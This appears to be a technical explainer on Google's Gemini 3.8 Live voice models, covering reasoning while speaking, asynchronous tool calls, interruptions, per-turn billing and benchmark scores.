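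The small model makes its first remark as soon as the user has finished, using only the question. The main model then starts reasoning and sends a signal each time it reaches a preliminary conclusion. After each signal, the small model adds one sentence based on the question, its earlier remarks and the main model's internal state. If the speech runs out while the main model is still working, the system prompts the small model to comment on the latest finished step. If the reasoning ends first, the system cancels any remarks still waiting, lets the current sentence finish and moves on to the answer.

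On the word problems in Spoken-MQA, this cut the average silence from 12.82 seconds to 0.36. Accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 88.5% for a version that thinks in silence and 74.5% for one that doesn't reason. Mini-Omni-Reasoner scored 73.2% on the same problems, but it is a smaller model. Mind-Paced Speaking, which starts from a stronger model, is still ahead of both.

However, the caller gets the answer later. Waiting for the last remark to finish added 4.34 seconds on average, so the time to answer would rise from about 13 seconds to about 17. Without the rules for cancelling remarks, the extra delay was almost 20 seconds.

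Faster hardware makes this problem relatively worse. The 12.82 seconds was for a reasoning speed of 40 tokens per second, which implies about 513 thinking tokens. At 160 tokens per second, those tokens would take 3.2 seconds, but the remarks still take as long to say, and the measured extra delay was 5.66 seconds. By this estimate, the talking model would start its answer after about 8.9 seconds and the silent one after about 3.2.

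In one of the paper's examples, the user says that Paige put 7 goldfish and 12 catfish in a pond and has 15 left, and asks how many disappeared. The model first restates the whole problem in 27 words, which would take almost 11 seconds to say at an ordinary pace, and then says that four fish are missing.

Three annotators nonetheless listened to each of 50 multi-step problems, without knowing which system was which, and preferred the talking version in 85.3% of cases. They found it more responsive in 99.3%. But the alternative was presumably a silence of ten seconds or more. They might have preferred the silent version if the choice had been between three seconds of silence and nine seconds of talking.

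### When early words contradict the finished reasoning

A voice model that starts talking before it has finished thinking may say something its later reasoning shows to be false. Xie and colleagues call this "anticipation drift". Du and colleagues give the example of a model that first puts a total loss at 48 units and later concludes, without explanation, that the net loss is 32.

The usual precaution is to teach the model to say nothing of substance at first. In the training examples for Mini-Omni-Reasoner, the silent thinking starts with the first step of the calculation, while the speech starts with a purely introductory phrase. Xie and colleagues then combined the two in the order the model would generate them, and used a GPT model to check whether the speech gave any result before the thinking had reached it. They discarded the examples in which it did.

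This works only if there is context to give first. The table compares models that finish thinking before they speak with versions that think while speaking. For STITCH and Mind-Paced Speaking, it uses the versions that start talking immediately.

| Problems | Tested by | Thinking first | Thinking while speaking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sums with short numbers | Wu and colleagues | 90.0% | 87.0% |
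| Sums with long numbers | Wu and colleagues | 88.4% | 71.7% |
| One-step word problems | Wu and colleagues | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Multi-step word problems | Wu and colleagues | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| Multi-step word problems | Ao and colleagues | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Word problems from GSM8K | Chiang and colleagues | 64.9% | 56.7% |
| Truth-teller and liar puzzles | Du and colleagues | 42.1% | 42.6% |

The biggest loss is on sums with long numbers. A word problem about a fish pond gives the model details to repeat while it works, but a question like "what is 48,271 plus 9,385?" gives it little to repeat. The reply naturally starts with the answer, so a model that speaks immediately has to stall or guess. Letting the speaker wait for just 80 thinking tokens raised the score on these sums to 84.9%, recovering about four fifths of the loss.

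STITCH's loss on GSM8K is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues took some of their multi-step problems from the same set, and their pair of models lost no accuracy on them. Separating the thinker from the speaker might explain the difference, or Step-Audio 2 might just be better at these problems than GLM-4-Voice. These papers report no comparison of the two designs on the same starting model.

Accuracy scores also miss some contradictions, because a reply that says 48 and then 32 counts as correct if 32 is the right answer. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4o check 1,310 of STITCH's replies to GSM8K problems for numbers that STITCH had not yet worked out in its silent thinking, and it found them in about 5% of the replies. These numbers may still be right, since the model can also calculate in the text it is about to speak, but it had no chance to check them before saying them.

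Du and colleagues had a judge model score each spoken reply 0 if its parts contradicted one another, 1 if they were consistent but disjointed, and 2 if they flowed well. Rewriting the training examples and rewarding fluent speech raised the average from 1.65 to 1.83. Only replies with the right final answer received the reward, so the model couldn't earn it with a fluent wrong answer. An average of 1.83 could mean that as many as 8.5% of replies contained a contradiction, or that none did and 17% were disjointed.

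Ao and colleagues instead make the answer take account of what the model has already said. Before the main model composes its answer, the system adds all the spoken remarks to its reasoning. For the training examples, the researchers had another model rewrite each answer so that it followed naturally from the remarks without changing its meaning. They report that the remarks and answers in their listening test were generally consistent, but give no figure.

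Consistency can make the final answer wrong if the remark was wrong. In another example, Julia's leaking boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet she rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The main model treats "64 seconds" as a mistake for 64 feet, and the small model says this aloud. An answer consistent with that remark would be 12.8 litres. The correct answer is 16 litres, because Julia rows 80 feet in 64 seconds.

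In the example, the user hears the remark and points out that 64 really is a number of seconds, so the model starts again and gets the correct answer, 16 litres. If the model had thought silently, the user would have found out about the mistake only at the end. But Ao and colleagues simulated this exchange to show what might be possible, and their system cannot yet handle interruptions.

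## Tool calls and interruptions during the conversation

A voice model has to check a hotel's booking system to find out whether a room is available on Friday, because it can't work that out by reasoning alone. It checks the system through a function call, which is a request for outside software to do something.

### From the spoken request to the result

When the app opens a session, it gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs, such as a date. If a caller asks for a room on Friday, the model generates a call such as `find_rooms` with Friday as the date, and the server sends the call to the app with an ID. The app runs the search and returns the result under the same ID. The model then tells the caller what the search found.

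With a blocking call, the model generates nothing until it has the result. If a flight search takes ten seconds, the caller hears ten seconds of silence. A faster model wouldn't help, because the delay is in the airline's system.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live can only make blocking tool calls, so a caller may have to wait in silence for the thinking and then for the search. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Live, supports both blocking and asynchronous calls, according to Google's *Tool use with Live API*, a guide from before the 3.8 launch.

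Asynchronous function calling lets the conversation continue while the app waits for a result. Google made this mode, which it labels NON_BLOCKING, the default in Gemini 3.8 Live and the only mode in Extended Thinking. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* gives the example of a caller who asks to book a flight to New York and then asks what time it is there. The model answers while the app is still booking the flight, and announces the booking once the result arrives.

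A developer can still cause a silence by mistake. The app receives the model's audio in a loop, and if the code waits in that loop for a ten-second search, the app can't receive more audio until the search ends. Google Cloud advises developers to run slow functions as background tasks.

It also suggests that the app send the model a text message telling it to say "I'm booking your ticket now, please wait". Extended Thinking produces its own fillers, so it may not need this message. Sending the message as a complete turn could also interrupt the model's reasoning.

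### Results that arrive late or twice

Asynchronous results can arrive in any order. If a caller asks about flights and hotels together, the hotel search may finish first. The IDs match each result to its tool call, but they don't indicate whether the caller still wants the result.

People often change a request halfway through. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test of voice agents that use tools, includes a caller who starts to book a flight, hesitates, and says "make that Boston". The agent must drop the earlier destination before it calls the booking function. With Google's default setting, a hesitation of more than about 800 milliseconds could end the caller's turn, and the model might then call the function with the wrong city.

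Corrections are harder to handle once the app has started work. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice agents with simulated users who added, withdrew or reprioritized requests while tools were running. The best agent obtained and reported all the required results in only 55% of cases. The five included the standard Gemini 3.8 Live but not Extended Thinking.

The model may also make the same tool call twice. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the model answers a question about the time in New York and then calls the booking function again while the first booking is still pending. An impatient "hello?" from the caller can also trigger a duplicate, which is a practical reason to fill silences.

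Google Cloud says an app can ignore a duplicate tool call if it hasn't yet returned the first result. The app should compare the arguments as well as the function's name, since a second search with a new date is probably a correction. Two identical booking calls could be a duplicate or a request for two tickets, so a booking function should take the number of tickets as an argument.

### What developers lose without function scheduling

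In the standard Gemini 3.8 Live, the app can attach a scheduling instruction to each tool result to control when the model mentions it. Extended Thinking does not support this. According to Google Cloud, sending it the scheduling field closes the session with an error, which would presumably end the call.

The table lists the three instructions and the closest substitutes. The substitutes are inferences from how the Live API works, not methods that Google recommends.

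| Instruction | When the model mentions the result | Closest substitute in Extended Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SILENT | Only if it becomes relevant later | Tell the model in its written instructions not to announce such results |
| WHEN_IDLE | When the current exchange has ended | Keep the result in the app until the conversation pauses |
| INTERRUPT | Immediately, dropping the current exchange | Send the news as text marked as a complete turn |

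All three substitutes have drawbacks. The model may not follow a written instruction, and Google Cloud warns that the standard model sometimes talks about a result even when the app has marked it SILENT. If the app holds a result back, the model can't use it in its reasoning. For example, a model working out which of two flights is cheaper with baggage fees included may finish the comparison without the fees if the app holds them until the conversation pauses. An urgent message about a gate change would interrupt the model, and the caller could lose an answer that was nearly ready.

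The standard model treats a tool result without a scheduling instruction as WHEN_IDLE. Google Cloud limits that default to models that support scheduling, so Extended Thinking may not wait for a pause. An agent that announces results without waiting can talk over itself. When He and colleagues tried to have Grok Voice 3.0 announce each result immediately, its speech overlapped, so they changed their software to wait until playback had finished.

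An app can still wait and send several results together. If three airline searches finish after three, five and nine seconds, the app can send all three at nine seconds, and the model can compare them in one reply. The caller then waits for the slowest search, although Extended Thinking can keep talking in the meantime.

### Payments and other actions that need a check first

Google Cloud recommends blocking calls for payments, bookings and account changes, so that the model can't confirm an outcome before it has the result. Extended Thinking doesn't accept blocking calls, so it could tell a caller that a payment has gone through before the bank has approved it. Google Cloud's own flight-booking example uses an asynchronous call, despite the recommendation.

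Written instructions can make a premature confirmation less likely, but they can't rule it out. The developer has much firmer control over the payment itself, because the app makes the payment and can block it.

One solution is to split the payment into two functions. The first checks the card and the amount and returns a reference number, but moves no money. The second makes the payment, but the app rejects it unless the check has succeeded and the caller has agreed to the amount. For a large payment, the app could ask the caller to press a button, so that approval doesn't depend on the model correctly hearing "yes".

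*Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (Deng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in Alibaba's open-source software for voice agents. When a customer-service action needs approval, a tool prepares the change, and the task pauses while the part of the system that talks to the customer asks for a decision. The tool makes the change only if the customer approves.

Developers who need blocking calls can use the standard Gemini 3.8 Live. However, if the caller says anything while a blocking tool call is running, the server cancels the tool call, even though the bank may already have taken the money. Google Cloud therefore says that such functions must be idempotent, meaning that running one twice has the same effect as running it once. A payment system can do this by recording each payment's reference number. If the same number arrives again, the system returns the first result instead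 of charging the card again. This also protects callers from duplicate tool calls in Extended Thinking.

### What happens when a caller interrupts

Voice activity detection keeps running while the model talks, and by default the start of speech cuts off the model's reply. Google's *Live API* reference, in a version that predates the 3.8 launch, also lists a NO_INTERRUPTION setting, which lets the model finish. That might be useful for reading out a legal notice, but it would be irritating in most conversations.

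When the server detects an interruption, it cancels the reply and discards whatever it has not yet sent. It then notifies the app, which has to stop playing audio and delete any still queued. The session history keeps only what the server had already sent.

The caller may not have heard everything the server sent, because the server generates audio faster than the app plays it. Suppose the server sends a ten-second answer in four seconds, and the caller interrupts after hearing three seconds. By then the server has sent 7.5 seconds of audio, so the history contains 4.5 seconds, or about 11 words, that the caller never heard. If those words included a price, the model might not mention it again.

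He and colleagues measured how much information callers lose in this way. Their simulated user interrupted an agent as it read out a five-item report, to ask a question or request a pause. Four of the five agents left out at least 23% of the items on average, more than one item per report, although the researchers had told every agent to resume unfinished reports. Differences between the audio sent and the audio heard could explain some of these omissions, but an agent can also fail to keep track of where it stopped.

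The server also discards pending function calls and sends the app their IDs. It can't stop a search or payment already running in the developer's own software, so the app has to do that. Google says in its reference that apps may try to undo the effects of a cancelled call. Releasing a reserved seat is usually easy, but an app can't unsend a text message. The app should then tell the model that the text was sent, or the model may send it again.

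These rules seem to conflict with Google Cloud's statement that tool execution is "completely independent of chat turns". According to the reference, the server cancels calls only when the app interrupts the model's turn, which may explain the discrepancy. If a caller asked about the time in New York while the model was silent, the flight booking would therefore keep running, but talking over the model would cancel it. Google does not state this distinction for Extended Thinking, so developers should test both cases.

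Listeners often say "okay" or "mm-hm" to show that they are following, not to interrupt. *DuplexLedger* (2026), a test of memory in voice agents, requires the agent to keep talking when the user says such a word. A detector that only distinguishes speech from silence could mistake the word for an interruption, stop the reply and cancel a search. Google lets developers make the detector less sensitive, but it may then miss a quiet "no, stop". Google DeepMind says its live models can tell direct engagement from background chatter, but doesn't mention acknowledgements like these.

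### Whether background reasoning survives an interruption

Google's capabilities guide and function-calling pages do not say whether background reasoning continues after an interruption. The guide says the server cancels "the ongoing generation" and keeps only what it has already sent. Thinking tokens are part of what the model generates, so on a literal reading the server would discard unfinished reasoning too.

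But Google wrote that rule for the Live API in general, and Google DeepMind advertises that its live models solve complex queries "without stalling the conversation". If any remark from the caller discarded the reasoning, callers would have to stay quiet until the answer came, and background reasoning would be much less useful. The server may treat a remark made while the model is silent differently from one that interrupts its speech, as it apparently does with function calls.

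Checking `interaction_status` won't show an app whether the reasoning survived an interruption, because IN_PROGRESS could refer to the old reasoning or to work on the new request. A timing test would be more informative. A tester could give the model a problem that takes it about ten seconds to solve, then interrupt after eight seconds with an unrelated question such as "what day is it?" If the reasoning survived, the answer to the original problem should come soon after the reply about the day. If the model had to start again, the answer would take about another ten seconds, and if it had dropped the problem, the answer would never come. The tester would have to repeat this many times, since thinking times vary.

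If the model loses its reasoning when a caller only says "okay", the caller is left frustrated. Keeping the reasoning can be worse when the caller has changed the request, because the model may finish answering the old one.

In Alibaba's software, Deng and colleagues separate interrupting the agent's speech from cancelling its task. Talking over the agent stops its voice but leaves the work running, and cancelling the work takes a separate command. If a task finishes while the user is speaking, the software holds the result until the user stops.

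A developer using Extended Thinking can do something similar for searches, though not for the model's own reasoning. When the server cancels a harmless search, the app can let it finish and store the result. If the model calls the same search again, the app can return the stored result immediately.

### A constructed example: changing the date of a booking

In this constructed example, a caller asks a hotel's voice agent to move a booking to Friday, then changes the date to Saturday while the Friday search is still running. All timings and prices are invented. The Friday search takes eight seconds and the Saturday search takes two.

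| Seconds after the first request | What happens | What the app does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | The model calls `find_rooms` for Friday | Starts search A |
| 1.2 | The model says "I'm checking Friday" | Plays the audio |
| 4.0 | The caller says "Sorry, I meant Saturday" | Keeps streaming the microphone |
| 6.6 | The model calls `find_rooms` for Saturday | Starts search B and marks A as outdated |
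| 8.6 | Search B finds a room for $140 | Sends the result to the model |
| 8.8 | The model offers the Saturday room and asks whether to book it | Plays the audio |
| 9.0 | Search A finds a room for $110 | Stores the result without sending it |

With a blocking call, the model would have said nothing between 1.0 and 4.0 seconds, so the caller wouldn't have known it was checking Friday.

The riskiest moment is at 9.0 seconds. If the app sent the model the Friday result then, the model might interrupt its own offer and announce a cheaper room on the wrong day, and the caller's "yes" could refer to either room. The app could send the result marked SILENT with the standard Gemini 3.8 Live, but it is safer to withhold it with Extended Thinking.

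The app also has to determine that the Saturday search replaces the Friday one. If the caller had said "check Saturday too", the model could have made the same second call, but the app would have needed to send both results. The developer can avoid this ambiguity by adding a field to `find_rooms` that the model sets to indicate whether the new search replaces an earlier one.

The caller spoke at 4.0 seconds, when the model was silent, so the Friday tool call probably remained pending. If the caller had spoken at 1.5 seconds, while the model was saying "I'm checking Friday", the server would have cancelled the reply and sent the app the ID of search A. The app would then have stopped the search or ignored its result, and the rest of the conversation would have been much the same.

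Neither search changes the booking. When the caller accepts the $140 room, the model calls a second function, `change_booking`, with the reference number from the Saturday result. The app checks that this number belongs to the latest search and that the room is still free. If the model sends Friday's number by mistake, the app refuses the change.

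## How it differs from the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Live

Gemini 3.8 Live and Extended Thinking have the same price per token. The standard model is cheaper only because it should generate fewer tokens, so the difference in cost between two calls depends on how much thinking and speech each model produces. The table summarizes the other differences given in Google's capabilities guide.

| | Gemini 3.8 Live | Extended Thinking |
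| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended use | Most voice agents that need fast replies | Requests that need more background reasoning |
| Kind of thinking | Interleaved reasoning | Background reasoning |
| Thinking level | None | Low, medium or high |
| Tool calls | Asynchronous by default, blocking optional | Asynchronous only |
| Function scheduling | Yes | No |
| Work can continue after `turnComplete` | Not mentioned | Yes |

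An app that switches from Extended Thinking to the standard model has to remove the thinking level from its settings. The standard model has the advantage in the two rows on tools because it gives the app more control over when the model waits for a tool's result and when it mentions one.

### What Google says about interleaved reasoning

Google says very little about interleaved reasoning in Gemini 3.8 Live. Its release notes list it as a feature and describe the model as suited to "real-time dialogue without reasoning delays". The capabilities guide adds only that developers can't adjust the reasoning.

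If the name means that the model alternates between reasoning and speech, Gemini 3.8 Live might resemble STITCH. But Google's description also fits a model that reasons between tool calls, for example after one flight search returns and before the next search, or a model that does both.

Listening to the model wouldn't easily show whether it thinks silently while speaking. If it did better on a maths problem when asked to explain its answer than when asked for a single word, it might have used the extra speaking time to think silently, or it might have worked the problem out aloud.

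The claim "without reasoning delays" is about what the caller experiences. Google still charges for thinking tokens, which are included in the output price of both models.

### What the two models share

Both models accept up to 128,000 input tokens and generate up to 64,000 output tokens, according to Google DeepMind. Audio takes up about 25 tokens per second, so 128,000 tokens would hold about 85 minutes of sound. But an audio-only session ends after 15 minutes, and a session with video ends after two, unless the developer turns on context compression, which discards the oldest part of the conversation.

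Both models can switch languages mid-conversation. Wheatley says they support 97 languages, while the capabilities guide lists 99. The guide counts simplified and traditional Chinese separately, as well as Brazilian and European Portuguese, which would account for the difference. The models choose the language automatically, and developers can't set it with a language code.

They also respond to what a camera or screen shows in near real time. The app sends video as separate images, at most one per second. That is enough to discuss a broken tap, but a warning light that flashes for a fifth of a second may never appear in an image.

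Extended Thinking is for questions that are still difficult even after the model has search results. A slow search alone is not a reason to choose it, because both models can call tools in the background.

### Where they are available

Both models have been generally available for production use since launch. Developers can use them through the Gemini API and try them in Google AI Studio, a website for testing Google's models. Wheatley mentioned an enterprise option for the standard model at launch. Consumers get Extended Thinking through Google's apps, such as Gemini Live.

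Google's release notes record no change to either model between the launch and 13 October, and Google DeepMind lists both as generally available. Google now calls Gemini 3.1 Flash Live a legacy preview model and recommends that developers move to Gemini 3.8 Live.

Developers can use either model for free within limits, but Google uses the content to improve its products. It doesn't do so on the paid plan, which is a good reason to pay before using either model with real customers.

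### Current prices

Google has a single price list for the two 3.8 Live models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live:

| Per million tokens | Input | Output, including thinking tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | $0.75 | $4.50 |
| Audio | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| Images and video | $1.00 | None |

The list doesn't show whether thinking tokens cost $4.50 or $12.00. The text price is more likely because thinking is normally text, but the cost example below shows both.

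Google also quotes audio prices of $0.005 a minute for input and $0.018 for output. If the caller and the model each spoke for five minutes, multiplying those rates by speaking time would give 11.5 cents, but the actual bill could be several times that.

This is because Google charges for the conversation so far in every turn (one user input and the model's response). Google's *Live API best practices* explains that the API keeps earlier speech as audio to preserve its tone, and that Google charges for it again at the input price each time. In *Pricing of Speech to Speech live model*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Damian asked whether the per-minute prices covered this. A Google employee replied that there is no flat per-minute price, and that ten seconds of talk cost much more at the end of a long session than at the start.

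In *Does Gemini Live native-audio bill cumulative prompt tokens on every turn?*, another developer, Surajkumar_Salimath, checked this by comparing the token counts logged for a set of calls with what Google had charged. The sum of the full counts from every turn matched the bill to within about 3%, while using only the last count from each call gave a figure 8.6 times too low.

The same post argues that cost depends on the number of turns, not the call's length, but one of its examples doesn't fit. A 5.8-minute call cost 37% less than a 5.6-minute call despite having more turns and tokens. The mix of text and audio may explain the difference, since audio input costs four times as much as text.

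### The cost of a ten-minute call

The following example assumes:

- 20 turns, in each of which the caller speaks for 15 seconds and the model for 15 seconds
- 25 tokens per second of speech in both directions
- 2,000 tokens of written instructions and tool descriptions, charged in every turn
- no charge for silence, and no video, transcripts, web searches or context compression

Each turn adds 30 seconds of speech, or 750 tokens, to the history. The second turn includes 750 old tokens, the third 1,500 and the twentieth 14,250. Over the whole call, the old tokens add up to 750 × (1 + 2 + … + 19) = 142,500.

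| Part of the bill | Tokens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caller's new speech | 7,500 | 2.25¢ |
| Model's new speech | 7,500 | 9.00¢ |
| Earlier speech, charged again | 142,500 | 42.75¢ |
| Instructions | 40,000 | 3.00¢ |
| Total before thinking | 197,500 | 57.00¢ |

Three quarters of the bill is for speech from earlier in the conversation, and that amount is the same for both models as long as they say the same things.

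Thinking tokens are extra. Google gives no typical token counts for the standard model or for the three thinking levels, so the next table uses invented averages. At the 200 tokens per second used earlier, 1,000 thinking tokens would take five seconds.

| Model and level | Thinking tokens per turn (assumed) | Call, thinking at text price | Call, thinking at audio price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
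| Gemini 3.8 Live | 100 | 57.9¢ | 59.4¢ |
| Extended Thinking, low | 200 | 58.8¢ | 61.8¢ |
| Extended Thinking, medium | 500 | 61.5¢ | 69.0¢ |
| Extended Thinking, high | 1,000 | 66.0¢ | 81.0¢ |

On these assumptions, Extended Thinking at the high thinking level costs 14% more than the standard model if Google charges the text price for thinking, and 36% more if it charges the audio price. The 14% figure is close to what Artificial Analysis found for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which cost 17% more per hour of input audio at the high level than at the minimal one.

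The gap would be wider if thinking tokens stayed in the history, because Google would charge for them again in every later turn. At the high level and the text input price, that would add another 14 cents. Google says it keeps earlier speech but doesn't mention earlier thoughts.

Extended Thinking's fillers and progress reports also cost money. Four extra seconds of narration in every turn would add about 8 cents, nearly as much as 1,000 thinking tokens per turn. Speech is the more expensive kind of output, and it certainly stays in the conversation history.

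The number of turns matters more than either. Splitting the same ten minutes of speech into 40 short turns would raise the cost before thinking from 57 cents to $1.05, while ten long turns would lower it to 33 cents. This is slightly awkward for a model designed to let people talk while it thinks. If a caller says "okay" after a progress report near the end of the call, and Google counts that as a turn, it costs more than 4 cents, enough to buy almost 10,000 thinking tokens.

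Some of the assumptions keep the estimate low. An app normally leaves the microphone on throughout, and Google may charge for the 15 seconds per turn when the caller is only listening. That would add about 24 cents to the call on either model. Longer instructions add 1.5 cents for every extra 1,000 tokens. The first 5,000 web search requests each month are free, and further requests cost 1.4 cents each. Transcripts should add less than a cent to the whole call.

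The effect of video is harder to estimate. Google Cloud's *Provisioned Throughput for Gemini Live API* counts 258 tokens for each second of video in a worked example, about ten times as many as for audio. But the API price list's $0.002 a minute implies only about 33 tokens a second. A developer who plans to use video should measure its effect first.

### Cutting the cost without cutting the thinking

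Old speech accounts for most of the cost, so the obvious remedy is context compression. When the history grows past a trigger set by the developer, the API discards the oldest tokens until the history reaches a target size. Google's example sets the trigger at 25,000 tokens and the target at 8,000. The ten-minute call ends with about 17,000 tokens in its history, so compression would never start with those settings.

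Lower compression settings may not work. Damian tried a trigger of 6,000 tokens and a target of 2,500 on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Compression worked as expected with typed input at similar settings, but with real speech the history grew to about 8,200 tokens without shrinking. A trigger of 12,000 failed the same way. These tests predate the 3.8 models, so developers should repeat them before relying on compression.

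Damian's workaround was to close the session at around 6,000 tokens, summarize the conversation as text and open a new session with the summary. In the ten-minute example, one restart halfway through would cut the cost, excluding thinking, from 57 cents to about 35. That saving is more than twice the cost of the high thinking level at the text price. The model would lose the caller's tone of voice from the first half, and a poor summary could omit an important detail.

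### Which requests justify Extended Thinking

Google's capabilities guide recommends the standard model for its short delay, while Google DeepMind recommends it for "efficient high-volume deployments" where costs have to stay low. Extended Thinking is for "difficult, multi-step challenges".

A rough test is whether a competent employee would need pen and paper to answer the question. Working out which phone plan is cheaper after fees, or how to reroute a trip with two fixed meetings and a late flight, may justify Extended Thinking. Opening hours and order tracking don't, even if the lookup takes ten seconds, because there is nothing to work out afterwards. Payments may be better on the standard model even when the rest of the conversation is complicated, because that model can wait for the bank's reply before it speaks.

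Price alone is a weak reason to avoid Extended Thinking. OpenAI advises developers of its voice agents to compare the cost per successful task, counting the cost of failed attempts, and the same method works here. If the standard model resolves half of a company's difficult calls at 57.9 cents a call, each success costs about $1.16. Extended Thinking at the high level, at 66 cents a call, would match that if it resolved 57% of them.

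The comparison favors Extended Thinking more when failed calls are expensive. If every unresolved call goes to a human agent at a cost of $5, the extra 8.1 cents per call pays for itself once Extended Thinking resolves two more calls in a hundred. A company whose callers mostly ask about opening hours won't see that gain, and at 100,000 calls a month it would pay about $8,000 more each month without any benefit.

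### Sending only the hard requests to Extended Thinking

The app specifies the model when it opens a session, so it can't switch between Extended Thinking and the standard model over the same connection. It can still divide work between them in other ways.

The simplest way to use both models is to choose between them before the call starts. A company could connect callers who press 1 for opening hours to the standard model and those who press 2 for a billing dispute to Extended Thinking. This avoids switching models during the call, but it fails when a caller's simple billing question turns out to be complicated.

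An app can also transfer a call from the standard model to Extended Thinking. While the standard model says "let me look into that," the app opens a session with Extended Thinking and sends it the conversation so far. The Live API accepts earlier turns as text, and Google recommends sending a single summary if the conversation is long. Both models offer the same voices, so the caller may not notice the change. Each later turn also costs less because the new session starts with a short text history instead of minutes of audio.

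The developer has to do more than change the model's name, because Extended Thinking handles tool calls and the end of a turn differently. The app must also track any search the first session started, or the result will arrive for a model that is no longer handling the call.

A third option is to use the standard model without Extended Thinking. It can send the hard question to a text model through an asynchronous tool call, then read out the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $3.75 per million output tokens until the end of 2026 and $7.50 after that, so 2,000 tokens of thinking would cost less than a cent now and 1.5 cents from January. The caller can keep talking in the meantime, and the app still controls when the model announces the result. But the text model receives only what the tool call contains, so if the standard model leaves out plan A's fee, the text model will calculate the wrong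 bill. The standard model also can't report real progress unless the app passes it on.

Handing over mid-call and calling a text model both depend on the standard model identifying hard questions. Google advises developers to state in each tool's description exactly when the model should call it. "Use this whenever the caller asks to compare two plans" describes a request the model can identify, so it doesn't have to assess its own ability as it would with "use this for difficult questions." A developer can then search transcripts for comparisons that the standard model tried to answer by itself.

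## What tests show about accuracy and delay

At launch, Extended Thinking ranked first on the Speech to Speech Index, Artificial Analysis' combined score for audio-to-audio models, with 82.6. Wheatley also reported scores of 97.7% on Big Bench Audio, 68.6% on the customer-service test τ-Voice and 35.1% on that test's banking version. The standard Gemini 3.8 Live came second in the Speech Agent Arena and first on EVA-Bench, a test from the business-software company ServiceNow.

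Most of these results don't depend on Google's word, although Wheatley qualifies them with "if Google is to be believed". Artificial Analysis runs the Arena and lists the index, Big Bench Audio and τ-Voice scores on its own leaderboard. It also runs the banking test, but its summary table has no column for that test, so it is unclear whether the 35.1% came from Artificial Analysis or from Google.

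Google divided the testing similarly for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. According to its *Model Evaluation* (2026), Google itself ran only ComplexFuncBench, which tests linked function calls for travel bookings, and took its other scores from Artificial Analysis and Scale AI. Artificial Analysis has some ties to Google, since in November 2026 it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind on an unrelated benchmark.

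The leaderboard lists Extended Thinking only at high, its maximum thinking level, so a developer who chooses low or medium can't assume the same accuracy or delay.

### Spoken logic puzzles

Big Bench Audio adapts written reasoning problems to speech, according to Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024). It has 250 questions of each of four kinds. The model has to work out whether an argument is valid, whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, how many items of some kind a person owns, or whether the last person in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth. Synthetic voices read the questions, the model answers aloud, and another AI model compares the reply with the official answer.

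Extended Thinking got 23 of the 1,000 questions wrong, compared with 83 for the standard model. Google doesn't say whether the two models share the same underlying network, so some of the difference may come from something other than extra thinking.

These scores look higher than they would on a test with open answers. Three of the four kinds of question have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed on those 750 questions would get about 375 right. The dataset is also public, so a model may have seen the questions in training, although there is no evidence that Google's models did.

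By late November, eight models on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard had higher scores than Extended Thinking, led by Ant Group's Ming-3.0-audio-flash at 99.8%. So many models score near the top that the test no longer separates them well. Extended Thinking beats Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at the high level by only 11 questions in a thousand, a difference that could be due to chance. Its improvement over that model is much clearer on customer-service calls.

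### Customer-service calls

Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service, designed τ-Voice. The tested model acts as a support agent for an airline, a shop or a telecom company. It gets a policy document and a set of tools, and must deal with a simulated customer who wants to change a flight, return a purchase or sort out a bill.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes 278 such cases, 50 for the airline and 114 for each of the other two. GPT-4.1 writes the customer's lines, and a text-to-speech model speaks them in one of seven voices. One customer is a man in a hurry with a strong French accent, and another is a woman in her early eighties who needs help with technology.

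The agent passes a case only if the company's database ends up in the one correct state. An agent that explains the return policy correctly but refunds the wrong item fails. There is no partial credit, and speed doesn't affect the score.

On τ-Voice, Extended Thinking resolved 68.6% of the cases, compared with 30.1% for the standard model and 37.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at the high level. In June, every model Artificial Analysis tested had scored below 53%. Extended Thinking's lead over the standard model is far larger on τ-Voice than on the logic puzzles, so these results are the best evidence that Extended Thinking is worth using for complicated calls.

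Unlike a real caller, the simulated customer reads the tested model's own transcript, so it doesn't have to understand the model's voice. If a model writes "fifteen dollars" but pronounces it like "fifty", the customer still gets the right amount.

In November, Artificial Analysis moved its charts to τ-Voice 2.0, which uses a newer simulated customer and 50 cases per industry. Its scores aren't comparable with the older ones. Despite the "2.0" in the leaderboard's headings, the figures in its summary table, including Extended Thinking's 68.6% and the scores of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, evidently still come from the first version. They didn't change after the move, and several match results published in June.

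EVA-Bench is a similar test with more than 200 business scenarios. Simulated callers hold whole conversations with the agent, with accents and background noise, and the test scores both accuracy and the caller's experience. Wheatley reports that the standard model placed first, but doesn't give its score or say where Extended Thinking placed.

That first place is hard to reconcile with the same model's 30.1% on τ-Voice. EVA-Bench may have easier cases, or its ranking may give weight to smooth conversation, which the standard model is good at. By October, Grok Voice 3.0, a model from Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXSI, led EVA-Bench on accuracy with 74%, according to *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google on speech-to-speech index* (Riley, 2026).

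### Why 97.7% on puzzles can go with 35.1% on banking

In the banking test, the model works for a fictional bank and answers questions about accounts, cards and payments. The bank's rules are spread over 698 documents, which the model has to search during the call. Artificial Analysis uses 97 cases and judges nearly all of them by the final state of the database. A score of 35.1% means success in 34 cases.

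A logic puzzle contains everything needed to answer it, and the model has to give only one answer. Suppose instead that a caller wants a refund of a foreign-transaction fee. The model has to:

- identify the caller and the right payment
- find the document that covers this fee on this type of card
- notice any exception, such as a limit of one refund a year
- ask the caller for whatever is still missing
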